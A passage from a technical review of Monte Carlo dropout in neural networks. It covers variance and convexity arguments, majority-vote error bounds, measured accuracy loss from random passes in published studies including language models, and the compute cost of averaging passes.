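The 1/*T* rule also depends on the masks being independent. A program that resets its random seed before every pass draws the same mask each time, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) describes a milder case, in which the third of three predictions is a copy of the first. The average of all three is then worse than the average of the first two. For squared error, the noise adds 5*V*/9 instead of *V*/2, because the copied prediction counts twice.

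### What determines the spread

For a unit that simply adds up its inputs, the spread follows from the mask. Let *c*ⱼ be the contribution of input *j* with dropout off, which is its activation times its weight. With dropout on, the contribution is *c*ⱼ × *m*ⱼ/(1 − *p*). The random factor has a variance of *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplying it by *c*ⱼ multiplies the variance by *c*ⱼ². The mask entries are independent, so the variances add up:

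*V* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × Σⱼ *c*ⱼ²

In the example above, this is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Raising the evaluation rate from 0.5 to 0.9 would multiply the spread by 9.

The variance also depends on how many inputs contribute to the output. If 200 inputs contribute 0.01 each, the output with dropout off is still 2, but the variance at a dropout rate of 0.5 is 0.02 instead of 2. Contributions with opposite signs cancel in the output, but both add to the variance. For example, contributions of 10 and −9 give an output of 1 with dropout off and a variance of 181 at a rate of 0.5.

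The spread of a whole network's outputs has no such simple formula, because nonlinear layers change the noise and later dropout layers add more. Engineers estimate the spread by running the network many times on the same input.

### Log loss

Suppose one random pass assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1. Their log losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. Averaging the two probabilities first gives 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.693.

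The mean does better because the log loss is convex: a straight line between any two points on its curve never runs below the curve. The average of the two losses lies on the line, and the loss of the average probability lies on the curve beneath it. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of passes. If *q* is the probability that a random pass gives the true class, then

−ln E[*q*] ≤ E[−ln *q*]

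The two sides are equal only if every pass gives the true class the same probability.

Melis and colleagues show in *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) that bounds on the difference between the two sides shrink as the predictions vary less. They also note that multiplying all the probabilities by the same number leaves the difference unchanged. Relative disagreement about a small probability can therefore matter as much as disagreement about a large one. For example, probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 produce the same difference as 0.9 and 0.1, about 0.51, although their variance is 100 times smaller.

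Jensen's inequality compares one pass with the mean of all masks, but what about the numbers in between? Mattei and Garreau show that, for any convex loss, adding a pass never raises the expected loss. The proof for going from two passes to three is short:

1. Three passes contain three different pairs, and the mean of all three passes is also the mean of the three pairs' means.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the three-pass mean is at most the average loss of the pairs' means.
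3. Every pair has the same expected loss, because all the masks come from the same distribution. Three passes therefore have an expected loss no higher than two.

The same steps work for any number of passes. Mattei and Garreau trace the theorem to work by Marshall and Proschan in 1965.

Jensen's inequality also links dropout training to the mean prediction. Training lowers the average loss of single random passes, and *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* proves that this average is an upper bound on the loss of the exact mean. Training therefore lowers this bound without computing the mean. Pan and colleagues report log losses averaged over single passes, so by the same inequality, averaging the predictions first would have given equal or lower losses.

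### Why accuracy has no such guarantee

The convexity argument doesn't apply to accuracy, because each prediction counts as either right or wrong. As the number of passes grows, the averaged prediction for each input settles on one answer. If that answer is wrong, averaging removes the correct answers that single passes would occasionally have given by luck.

This is easiest to see with a majority vote, which picks the class that most passes choose. Suppose a two-class task has three inputs, and a random pass classifies them correctly with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 1.

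| | Chance of being right on each of the first two inputs | Chance of being right on the third | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random pass | 0.45 | 1 | 63% |
| Vote of 11 passes | 0.37 | 1 | 58% |
| Vote of 101 passes | 0.16 | 1 | 44% |
| Vote of all masks | 0 | 1 | 33% |

The mean prediction ends up with the same 33% if the passes are equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

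A small change in the probabilities reverses the outcome. If they are 0.55, 0.55 and 1, the single-sample accuracy is 70%, but the vote of all masks is always right. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) discusses the extreme case, in which each random voter is barely better than chance on every input but the vote is perfect.

Mattei and Garreau observed both effects in a real dropout network. They trained it, with a dropout rate of 0.5, to distinguish melanomas from harmless growths in small skin images. They averaged growing numbers of random passes on 443 test images and repeated this 500 times. The log loss fell as they added passes, but accuracy showed no clear trend. They then split the images by whether the average of a very large number of passes classified them correctly. Accuracy rose with the number of passes on the images that this average classified correctly and fell on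 the others.

They also prove that this pattern eventually appears under certain conditions on how the predictions vary. With more than two classes, the proof that accuracy falls covers only inputs where the true class has the lowest average score.

### How much harm can voting do?

A majority vote can be wrong on an input only if at least half the passes are wrong on it. Each input the vote gets wrong therefore adds at least 1/2 to the average number of mistakes per pass, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the average single-pass error rate. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) traces this bound to work by McAllester in 1998.

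In the three-input example, the single-pass error is 37% and the vote's error is 67%, not far below the limit of 73%. Theisen, Kim and colleagues construct cases arbitrarily close to the limit in *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023). In a similar case for dropout, every pass is right on the same 90% of inputs, and a pass is right 49% of the time on each of the others. The error rate is 5.1% for single passes and 10% for a vote of all masks.

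The bound does not apply to the mean prediction, because one very confident pass can outweigh several less confident ones. The earlier "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 average to 0.43, so the mean prediction is wrong although only one of the three passes is. Its error in this example is three times the average error of the individual passes.

Such cases seem to be rare. Theisen and colleagues show that voting can't raise the error rate under a condition they call competence, which requires narrow correct majorities to be at least as common as equally narrow wrong ones. Formally, if *W* is the share of wrong votes on an input, then for every *t* between 0 and 1/2, inputs with *t* ≤ *W* < 1/2 must be at least as common as inputs with 1/2 ≤ *W* ≤ 1 − *t*. The three-input example doesn't meet this condition because both of its narrow majorities are wrong.

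The condition was checked on held-out data for several kinds of ensemble, including separately trained networks and random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees. It held in nearly every case, with slight violations on two small text tasks. None of these ensembles used dropout, so the results are only indirect evidence that voting over dropout masks is safe.

The disagreement between passes also limits how much voting can change accuracy, and estimating it doesn't require any correct answers. Voting can change accuracy only on inputs where a single pass differs from the vote, and Theisen and colleagues show that this happens no more often than two random passes differ from each other. They use this to limit how much voting can help, but the same argument limits how much it can hurt. If two random passes disagree on 1% of inputs on average, voting over all masks can't raise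 or lower accuracy by more than one percentage point.

### Does more noise help the average?

The ambiguity decomposition describes the benefit of averaging in terms of disagreement. It comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, where ambiguity means disagreement among the networks in an ensemble. For *T* passes with outputs *f*₁ to *f*ₜ and mean *f̄*, it is

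(*f̄* − *y*)² = average of (*fᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*fᵢ* − *f̄*)²

So the squared error of the mean is the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves this by expanding the square, as in the derivation above. The middle term vanishes because the members' deviations from their mean sum to zero. The decomposition is exact for the passes drawn, whereas the earlier identity concerns an average over all masks.

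It also works for probabilities. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to averaged forecasts of yes-or-no questions, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 for an event that happens have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. Their disagreement is 0.16, and the squared error of their mean is 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25.

Noise that makes passes disagree usually also makes each of them worse, so more disagreement is not always better, despite the minus sign. *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on ensembles for tabular data, points out that the ensemble's error falls only if disagreement grows by more than the members' average error.

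For a unit that only adds up its inputs, the spread and the expected single-pass error grow by the same amount. In the two-input example, raising the evaluation rate from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the spread from 2 to 8 and the expected single-pass error from 2.25 to 8.25. The exact mean still has an error of 0.25, but it now takes 32 passes instead of 8 to reach an expected error of 0.5 by averaging.

A nonlinear unit can behave differently because noise shifts its mean. Consider again the ReLU whose inputs contribute 2 and −1. With the weights fixed, its mean output at an evaluation rate of *p* is 1 + *p*. If the true value is 1.5, the errors are as follows:

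| Evaluation rate | Mean output | Average single-pass error | Disagreement over all masks | Error of the exact mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.85 | 13.76 | 0.09 |

Up to a dropout rate of 0.5, disagreement between passes grows faster than the single passes worsen, so the mean improves; above 0.5, disagreement grows more slowly than they worsen, so the mean gets worse. The mean improves in this example only because the noise happens to move it towards the true value. If the true value were 1, any noise would make the mean worse.

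Melis and colleagues varied the dropout rate used to evaluate a trained language model without changing its weights. As they raised the rate from zero to the full training rate in ten steps, the log loss on the training data rose at every step, from 2.731 to 2.878. The effect on new data can be different.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, compared ensembles of small and larger networks on MNIST digits, training each network on its own resample of the data. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones had a lower ensemble loss because they were much better individually.

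The best amount of disagreement also depends on the size of the ensemble. In another MNIST experiment by Wood and colleagues, random forests did worse than ordinary bagged trees in small ensembles and better in large ones. The trees in the forests varied more, which helped once there were enough trees to average out the variation. Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, found a similar effect in a mathematical model of linear learners, where large ensembles benefit from members that overfit individually. These results come from separately trained models. Random passes share their weights, so the same may not be true of them.

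For log loss, the decomposition depends on the type of average. Wood and colleagues show that with a renormalised geometric mean, one can calculate the disagreement term without knowing the true class. With the arithmetic mean that Monte Carlo dropout uses, the benefit of averaging is still never negative, but its size depends on the true class.

They also prove that no measure of disagreement that ignores the true class can determine how much combining predictions improves accuracy. In the earlier voting examples, two passes disagree equally often whether each is right with probability 0.45 or 0.55, but voting lowers accuracy at 0.45 and raises it at 0.55.

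### When a steady accuracy hides changing answers

A network's accuracy can be almost the same in every run even though many of its answers change. Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs, each input gets its own dropout mask, and a random pass is right on each with probability 0.8. The number of correct answers in a run then has a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 12.6, or about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy.

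The chance that an input is right in one run and wrong in the other is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so two runs differ in this way on 320 of the 1,000 inputs on average. About 160 go from right to wrong and about 160 from wrong to right, so the total number correct hardly changes.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, gives the general formula. If mistakes on different inputs are independent and *εᵢ* is the probability of a mistake on input *i*, the variance of accuracy over *n* inputs is

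(1/*n*²) × Σᵢ *εᵢ*(1 − *εᵢ*)

The deviation therefore shrinks as the test set grows, even if each answer is as unstable as before. It also depends on whether mistakes tend to occur together, as they may when all inputs in a run share one mask. All the networks in this table have an average accuracy of 80%:

| Case | Standard deviation of accuracy | Inputs right in one run and wrong in another |
|---|---|---|
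| 800 inputs always right, 200 always wrong | 0 points | 0% |
| 1,000 inputs, each right with probability 0.8, separate masks | 1.3 points | 32% |
| 10,000 inputs, each right with probability 0.8, separate masks | 0.4 points | 32% |
| 1,000 inputs, each right with probability 0.8, shared mask, correlation of 0.05 between mistakes | 9.0 points | 32% |

Jordan found this pattern when the randomness came from retraining a network rather than from dropout masks. He trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The formula predicted that accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points across runs, and the actual figure was 0.149. But one test image was classified correctly in only 36% of the runs and another in 61%. *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also compares repeated training runs, but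 of text classifiers. Many of the inputs whose labels changed had highly variable scores and an average confidence of around 0.5.

The distinction matters for studies that use the deviation to measure stability. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, ran 19 language models 100 times each with dropout on. Their main measure of stability was the standard deviation of accuracy across runs. It was 0.000 for one model, and they concluded that the model's answers rarely changed.

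That conclusion is reasonable for a deviation so close to zero. According to their methods section, the test set has 200 inputs, so even one input that was right in half the runs would produce a deviation of 0.25 percentage points. But small deviations above zero are much less reassuring. With separate masks, a deviation of 1.5 points on 200 inputs would mean that two runs differ on about 18 inputs, or 9%. Researchers can measure this directly by counting how many answers change between runs.

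## How much accuracy does a single random pass lose in practice?

At the dropout rate used in training, a single random pass usually seems to lose little accuracy compared with the deterministic pass, often a percentage point or two. The loss grows as the dropout rate at evaluation rises, and at high enough rates the network does no better than guessing. Few studies measure this loss directly, and some of them have flaws that make individual numbers hard to trust.

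### Varying the two rates separately

The most systematic measurements come from Pan and colleagues. They trained networks on MNIST digits, with two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 ReLU units each and dropout on the hidden layers. They trained each network at one rate and ran it at another. They also varied the training set from 10,000 to 60,000 images and measured how the log loss of random passes changed as the data grew. They found three regimes, which they named after states of the brain:

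- *Eumentia*, at low training and evaluation rates. Accuracy is close to 100%, and more data lowers the log loss.
- *Dementia*, at a low training rate and a high evaluation rate. Accuracy falls towards 10%, which is guessing for ten digits, and more data raises the log loss.
- *Amentia*, at a high training rate. The network fails to learn, and more data makes almost no difference.

They plotted log loss against the evaluation dropout rate for each training set size to find the boundary between the first two regimes. The curves cross at a rate below which networks trained on more data have lower loss, and above which they have higher loss. The last two columns convert each rate *p* into *p*/(1 − *p*), the variance of the random factor that multiplies each activation.

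| Training rate | Evaluation rate at the crossing | Variance of the factor in training | Variance of the factor at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.43 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.67 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

A network evaluated at the dropout rate it was trained with is well inside the first regime in every row. Training at a higher rate also makes the network tolerate more variance. The variance at the crossing is more than three times as large after training at a rate of 0.5 as after training at 0.1.

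Pan and colleagues also held the evaluation rate at 0.7 and varied the training rate. More data raised the loss at training rates below about 0.25, lowered it between 0.25 and 0.7, and made little difference above 0.7. These boundaries are approximate, since they don't quite match the table, where an evaluation rate of 0.7 corresponds to a training rate of about 0.18.

The crossing marks the dropout rate at which extra training data stops lowering the log loss. Accuracy does not collapse there, and it declines too gradually for Pan and colleagues to locate a boundary from it.

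They also argue that the change resembles a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, a type of phase transition known from two-dimensional materials. The evidence for this is weak, because a more conventional transition fitted the data about equally well. On a measure of misfit where a good fit would score about 1, the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless fit scored 26.6 and the conventional fit 27.4 at a training rate of 0.1, and they scored 188 and 181 at a rate of 0.5. The two fits differ by no more than 0.01 on where each crossing falls, so the table doesn't depend on which is right.

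All three regimes appeared at every width and depth tested, although the boundaries between them moved. Every network was fully connected and classified MNIST digits, so the figure of 0.6 may not apply to other networks.

### Why more data can raise the loss

Pan and colleagues suggest that dropout confuses the network in the second regime, but don't test a mechanism. One likely explanation is that networks trained on more data are more confident, and log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

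Suppose there are two classes, and each random pass gives its chosen class a score 2 higher than the other. The log loss is 0.13 when the pass is right and 2.13 when it is wrong. Now suppose that training on more data doubles this lead to 4 without changing any answers. The log loss becomes 0.02 for a right answer and 4.02 for a wrong one. Whether this helps depends on how often passes are wrong:

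| Share of passes that are wrong | Average log loss, lead of 2 | Average log loss, lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 5.4% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.82 |

The more confident network has the lower loss at low noise, because few passes are wrong, and the higher loss at high noise, because many are. The two columns therefore cross, as the measured curves do. Accuracy is the same in both columns.

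This is consistent with another result from Pan and colleagues, who found that in the second regime accuracy hardly changed as they added data, while the log loss kept rising. Fitting a softmax temperature to the random passes for each training set size could test the explanation. If confidence is the cause, most of the rise in log loss should disappear.

### Why the training rate affects tolerance

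Training with dropout penalises large contributions from individual inputs, because the expected squared error of a random pass includes the variance of the output. For a unit that adds up its inputs, this variance is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the sum of the squared contributions, where *p* is the dropout rate. The penalty's weight is therefore 0 without dropout, 0.11 at a training rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5.

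Consider two units that both output 1 with dropout off. The first adds contributions of 0.5 and 0.5, and the second adds 10 and −9. Training without dropout does not favor the first, but with a dropout rate of 0.1 at evaluation, the variance of the output is 0.06 for the first unit and 20 for the second. A network trained with little or no dropout can contain many units like the second, which give the right output only when all their inputs are present.

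The formula is exact only for units that add up their inputs, but it predicts the direction of the trend in Pan and colleagues' table. It also suggests that networks trained without dropout should be the least tolerant of it at evaluation. Pan and colleagues fitted no boundary for training dropout rates below 0.1, so their crossings don't test this.

### Nineteen fine-tuned language models

Caiado and Hahsler measured single-sample accuracy on language tasks. They tested 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, with between about 4 million and 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They fine-tuned the models on 800 true-or-false items. The models had to judge either whether a proposed answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage was correct ("memory" items) or whether a sentence was the right continuation of an everyday scene ("reasoning" items). They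 then ran each model on the test set 100 times at a dropout rate of 0.1, scored each run and averaged the scores.

Ten of the 19 models were more accurate with dropout off. These five lost the most:

| Model | Dropout off | Random passes at a rate of 0.1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base-SQuAD2 | 73.5% | 49.7% | 23.8 |
| ALBERT-base-v2 | 64.0% | 48.9% | 15.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 80.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 |
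| ELECTRA-base | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |
| SpanBERT-base | 74.5% | 70.1% | 4.4 |

The first model had already been trained on question answering. Caiado and Hahsler suspect that such specialised models develop finely tuned representations that noise easily disrupts.

The average loss across all 19 models was much smaller. Memory accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.2%, and reasoning accuracy from 50.8% to 49.2%. The test set has equal numbers of memory and reasoning items, so overall accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

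These two sets of results are consistent only if many of the other models improved. The five models in the table lost 59.5 points in total, but an average loss of 1.4 points over 19 models is only about 27 points. The other 14 models would therefore need to have gained about 33 points, an average of 2.4 each. A dropout rate of 0.1 is unlikely to improve so many models by that much.

The two models with the largest losses, RoBERTa-base-SQuAD2 and ALBERT, also varied between runs about as much as random guessing would. Their accuracies had standard deviations of 3.1 and 3.4 points, while guessing on 200 true-or-false questions gives an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This could be because the rows compare networks from separate fine-tuning runs, some of which failed. Caiado and Hahsler set the dropout rates before loading each model, so this is possible, although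 they describe testing each model at all the rates after training. If some runs did fail, dropout noise at evaluation may have caused only part of the 24-point loss, or none of it.

The test set is also small. The abstract gives its size as 1,000 items, but according to the methods section, 800 of those were for training and 200 for testing. With 200 items, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 3 points, and SpanBERT's loss of 4.4 points is about nine questions.

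Another problem with ALBERT's result is that its accuracy varied between the 100 runs even with dropout off, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Those runs should have given identical answers, so some source of randomness was still on, perhaps a dropout layer that the rate settings did not reach.

### Does dropout hurt memory more than reasoning?

Caiado and Hahsler also raised the evaluation rate to 0.6 in the attention layers, in the feed-forward layers (the other main component of these models), and in both. These are the averages over all the models:

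| Rate in attention layers | Rate in feed-forward layers | Memory accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

The results don't support their conclusion that memory depends on stable, precise activations, whereas reasoning uses redundant ones that survive the noise. Guessing gives 50% on these questions, and the models were already close to that on the reasoning items with dropout off, so their accuracy could hardly fall. At a dropout rate of 0.1, reasoning accuracy fell slightly more than memory accuracy. A fair comparison needs two tasks on which the models do equally well without dropout.

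The memory column is more informative. A dropout rate of 0.6 in either component removed most of what the models had learned about these items. The paper's conclusion gives the average memory loss under high dropout as 8.7 points, which doesn't match the paper's table.

Caiado and Hahsler advise against Monte Carlo dropout for specialised models, but they averaged the accuracies of separate runs and never measured the accuracy of the averaged predictions. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether averaging the predictions would have recovered the lost accuracy. They measured stability by the deviation in accuracy between runs, which also misses changes that cancel out, as when one answer becomes correct and another becomes wrong.

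### A random pass that beat the deterministic pass

In Gardoș's deepfake study, the larger network scored 98.7% with one random pass per image, 97.0% with the deterministic pass and 96.5% with the mean of 20 passes. The 98.7% comes from a single draw of the masks, so the results may not mean that noise improved accuracy or that averaging reduced it.

Gardoș's other experiments include nominal repeats of all three measurements on the same number of images. One varies the number of passes, and the other varies the evaluation rate and includes a rate of zero:

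| | Correct in the main results | Correct in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| One random pass | 592 of 600 | 589 of 600 |
| Deterministic pass | 582 of 600 | 584 of 600 |
| Mean of 20 passes | 579 of 600 | 589 of 600 |

The single pass's lead over the mean disappeared, and the dropout masks seem unlikely to be the only cause. Averaging 20 passes removes most of the variation between draws, yet the mean prediction's score changed by ten images. The deterministic pass uses no masks, and its score still changed by two images. With the dropout rate set to zero, the passes should have been identical, but they still differed slightly.

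The convexity results also give a check on such a table. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Its average over masks can't be higher for the mean of 20 passes than for a single pass. In the main results it was 0.0135 for the mean and 0.0125 for the single pass, which reverses the expected order. In the repeat it was 0.0122 and 0.0177, as expected. When a table shows the reversed order, either the draw was unusual or the rows differ in more than the number of passes.

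There is some evidence that the single pass's advantage is real. It also had the highest accuracy on the smaller network, at 95.3% against 93.0% for the deterministic pass. On fake images from generators absent from the training data, it led the deterministic pass by half a point on the larger network and by one point on the smaller one. But each single-pass figure again comes from only one random set of masks. For the larger network, Gardoș gives 95% intervals of 97.7% to 99.5% for the single pass and 95.5% to 98.3% for the deterministic pass. These intervals come from resampling the results, so they don't show how much the results would change with a new set of masks. Gardoș also checked two more seeds and describes the trends as similar, but the tables cover only the first seed.

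Running the test set 100 times with new masks, as Caiado and Hahsler did, would show whether a typical random pass beats the deterministic one. This takes only five times as much computation as averaging 20 passes.

### Adding dropout after training

An engineer can also insert dropout into a network that never had it. Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) made an early measurement of the effect in *Defensive Perception*, using a network that labels every pixel of a driving scene as road, car, sky and so on. They trained it on daytime images, then inserted a dropout layer after every convolution, the main type of layer in image networks. They wanted to know whether a car could use the output of a random pass directly, which would save computing a separate deterministic pass.

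| Evaluation rate | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 |

Dropout at rates up to 0.4 added less than one percentage point to the error. Vogt and colleagues conclude that rates up to 0.6 are safe for this network and dataset.

This is surprisingly little damage, given that at a rate of 0.9 each inserted layer removes nine tenths of the activations and multiplies the rest by ten. The task may be part of the reason, since much of a driving scene is large areas of road and sky, which are easy to label. Vogt and colleagues give only one rounded figure per rate, for one network, and don't report the variation between masks. It would be risky to assume that other networks tolerate dropout this well.

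### Why many language models have no dropout

The question matters for large language models because many of them train without dropout. According to Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, these models usually see each piece of training text only once, so they overfit very little and dropout has little to prevent. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, while no dropout is reported for LLaMA and other recent open models.

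Liu, Bauer and Manning tested whether dropout still helps by pretraining a BERT model and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted text better. The Pythia models trained without it were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the BERT model trained without it was better at answering questions after fine-tuning. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also gave worse results than using none.

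These experiments varied the dropout rate used in training and were not designed to measure the effect of dropout at evaluation. The question-answering test may be an exception, since the appendix gives its dropout rate as 0.1 "during training and evaluation". If this is accurate, the scores come from random passes, and the model pretrained without dropout still did better. But fine-tuning also used dropout, so the model could have adapted to the noise.

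A model of this kind has either no dropout layers or a dropout rate of zero, so putting it into training mode doesn't produce random passes unless someone adds noise to it.

### Measurements on large language models

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of noise to eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters. According to the models' technical reports, none of them was trained with dropout. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the models could detect the noise, but they first had to find out how much noise the models could take and still answer simple questions.

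They showed each model two sentences on different topics and asked, for example, which one was about animals. They applied dropout while the model processed one of the sentences, at the outputs of the attention and feed-forward components in every layer. Each answer came from one random pass. All the models scored perfectly at low rates. The table gives the highest rate tested before accuracy first fell below 95%:

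| Model | Highest dropout rate before accuracy fell below 95% |
|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.66 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.86 |

So training without dropout doesn't make a model fragile on every task. The two smallest models have the lowest limits, but size can't fully explain the differences, because the limits for models of 31 to 36 billion parameters range from 0.54 to 0.86.

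This test is easy, though, because the noise affected only one sentence, and the model processed the other sentence and the question normally. It could answer by elimination: if the clean sentence is about a city, the noisy one must be about animals. In a second test, which removes this shortcut, the researchers showed a single noisy sentence and asked questions such as whether it was in English. For most models, correct "yes" answers became only slightly less common towards the top of the range in the table, but answering these questions still requires only a rough impression of the sentence.

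The design of these models probably also helps. Each component adds its output to a signal that bypasses it, and the researchers applied dropout before this addition. Dropout therefore disturbs what each component adds, while the words' original representations still pass through.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of noise on a harder task in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*. They added small random numbers to the activations in the upper feed-forward layers of Llama-2-7B-chat while it solved mathematical word problems. Accuracy was 24.09% with the noise and 23.64% without it.

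This difference could easily be due to chance. The test has 1,319 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The researchers also scored the majority vote of ten sampled answers, so the figures are not single-sample accuracies.

A single answer with dropout on could do worse, because the model writes out its reasoning before answering, which gives the noise many chances to cause a mistake, and a vote of ten answers can hide such mistakes. If each word has a 0.1% chance of changing in a way that ruins the answer, a one-word answer avoids such a change 99.9% of the time, but a 200-word answer avoids it only 82% of the time.

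The other reason is that dropout noise is proportional to the activation. At a rate of 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for an activation of 1 and 10 for an activation of 100. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues added random numbers of at most 0.07, whatever the size of the activation. Dropout could therefore do much more damage in a model that relies on a few very large activations.

Neither study reports the single-sample accuracy of a large model with dropout on throughout a long answer. This measurement would also be useful for large models trained with dropout, such as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (2026), which Fornasiere and colleagues cite as a recent example. Such a model should tolerate the noise better, according to the argument about training rates.

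## When does averaging random passes beat switching dropout off?

Averaging many random passes removes most of the noise that makes a single random pass worse, but switching dropout off removes all of it and takes only one pass. The two methods usually have similar accuracy. Averaging helps most clearly with log loss, when the network is overconfident on new data. Even then, adjusting the softmax temperature of the deterministic pass can give most of the same benefit.

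### How many passes does averaging need?

Srivastava and colleagues compared averaging with a single deterministic pass on MNIST digits, using the mean prediction of a growing number of random passes on each test image. Averaging needed about 50 passes to match the deterministic pass's error. With more passes, its error was slightly lower, but the difference was well within one standard deviation.

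The mean of *T* random passes has sampling noise, with variance that falls as 1/*T*, while the deterministic pass has none. With 5 or 10 passes, the mean prediction can therefore be worse than the deterministic one, even if the exact average over all masks is better.

Beyond a certain point, more passes make little difference. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty methods for two-class problems, used 200 passes and found no significant change with 50 or 500. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, found diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 30 passes in a network that marks blood vessels in retinal photographs.

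### What do T passes cost?

In Maganti's study, an image took 0.08 seconds with dropout off and 2.65 seconds with 30 random passes.

The passes don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. Gal and Ghahramani point out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) that the running time is then the same as for one pass. The simplest way is to put several copies of each input in a batch, as *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) does with ten. But the total computation is still *T* times as large, and the larger batch needs more memory. Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, divide the samples among several graphics processors, which saves time and reduces the memory that each one needs, but doesn't reduce the total amount of hardware.

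Storing and reusing results reduces the computation itself, because everything before the first active dropout layer is the same in every pass and needs computing only once. Ma and Kaewell (2020), in *Fast Monte Carlo Dropout and Error Correction for Radio Transmitter Classification*, measured the saving in an 18-layer network with dropout just before the last layer. The part before dropout took about 25 times as long as the part after it. By these figures, 50 passes take (25 + 50)/26 ≈ 2.9 times as long as one pass, instead of 50 times. Maganti's network also has dropout only before its last layer, so most of its 2.65 seconds probably went on repeating identical calculations.

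If a network has dropout in earlier layers too, Ma and Kaewell switch it off in those layers at test time. The average then covers only the masks of the later layers, so this shortcut is no longer exact. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) uses the same shortcut for text classifiers.

Averaging random passes takes the least compute when dropout comes only before the last layer, but that is also where it helps least. The deterministic pass already gives the renormalised geometric mean of all the masks' predictions, and it usually picks the same class as the arithmetic mean.

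Other methods save work in different ways:

- *MC-CIM* (2021), a hardware design, starts from the previous pass's sums and adds or subtracts only the units whose mask entries have changed. In an example with two layers of ten units, 100 passes needed about 52% of the usual multiplications. This fits a dropout rate of 0.5, at which two masks differ on half the units on average.
- *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) replaces sampling with one pass that carries a mean and a variance for every unit through each layer. It ignores correlations between units, so the result is approximate.
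- *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps random sampling but develops estimators that need less computation for the same mean and variance.

### One training objective, many predictors

Melis and colleagues show in *Pushing the bounds of dropout* that the same training objective fits a family of predictors, and that the deterministic pass fits the training data best. They therefore argue against the idea, often used to justify averaging, that the deterministic pass is a fast approximation to the mean prediction.

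Dropout training lowers the average log loss of single random passes. Let *q*ₖ be the probability that a random pass gives to class *k*. The *power mean* of these probabilities over masks is

*M*ₖ = (E[*q*ₖ^α])^(1/α)

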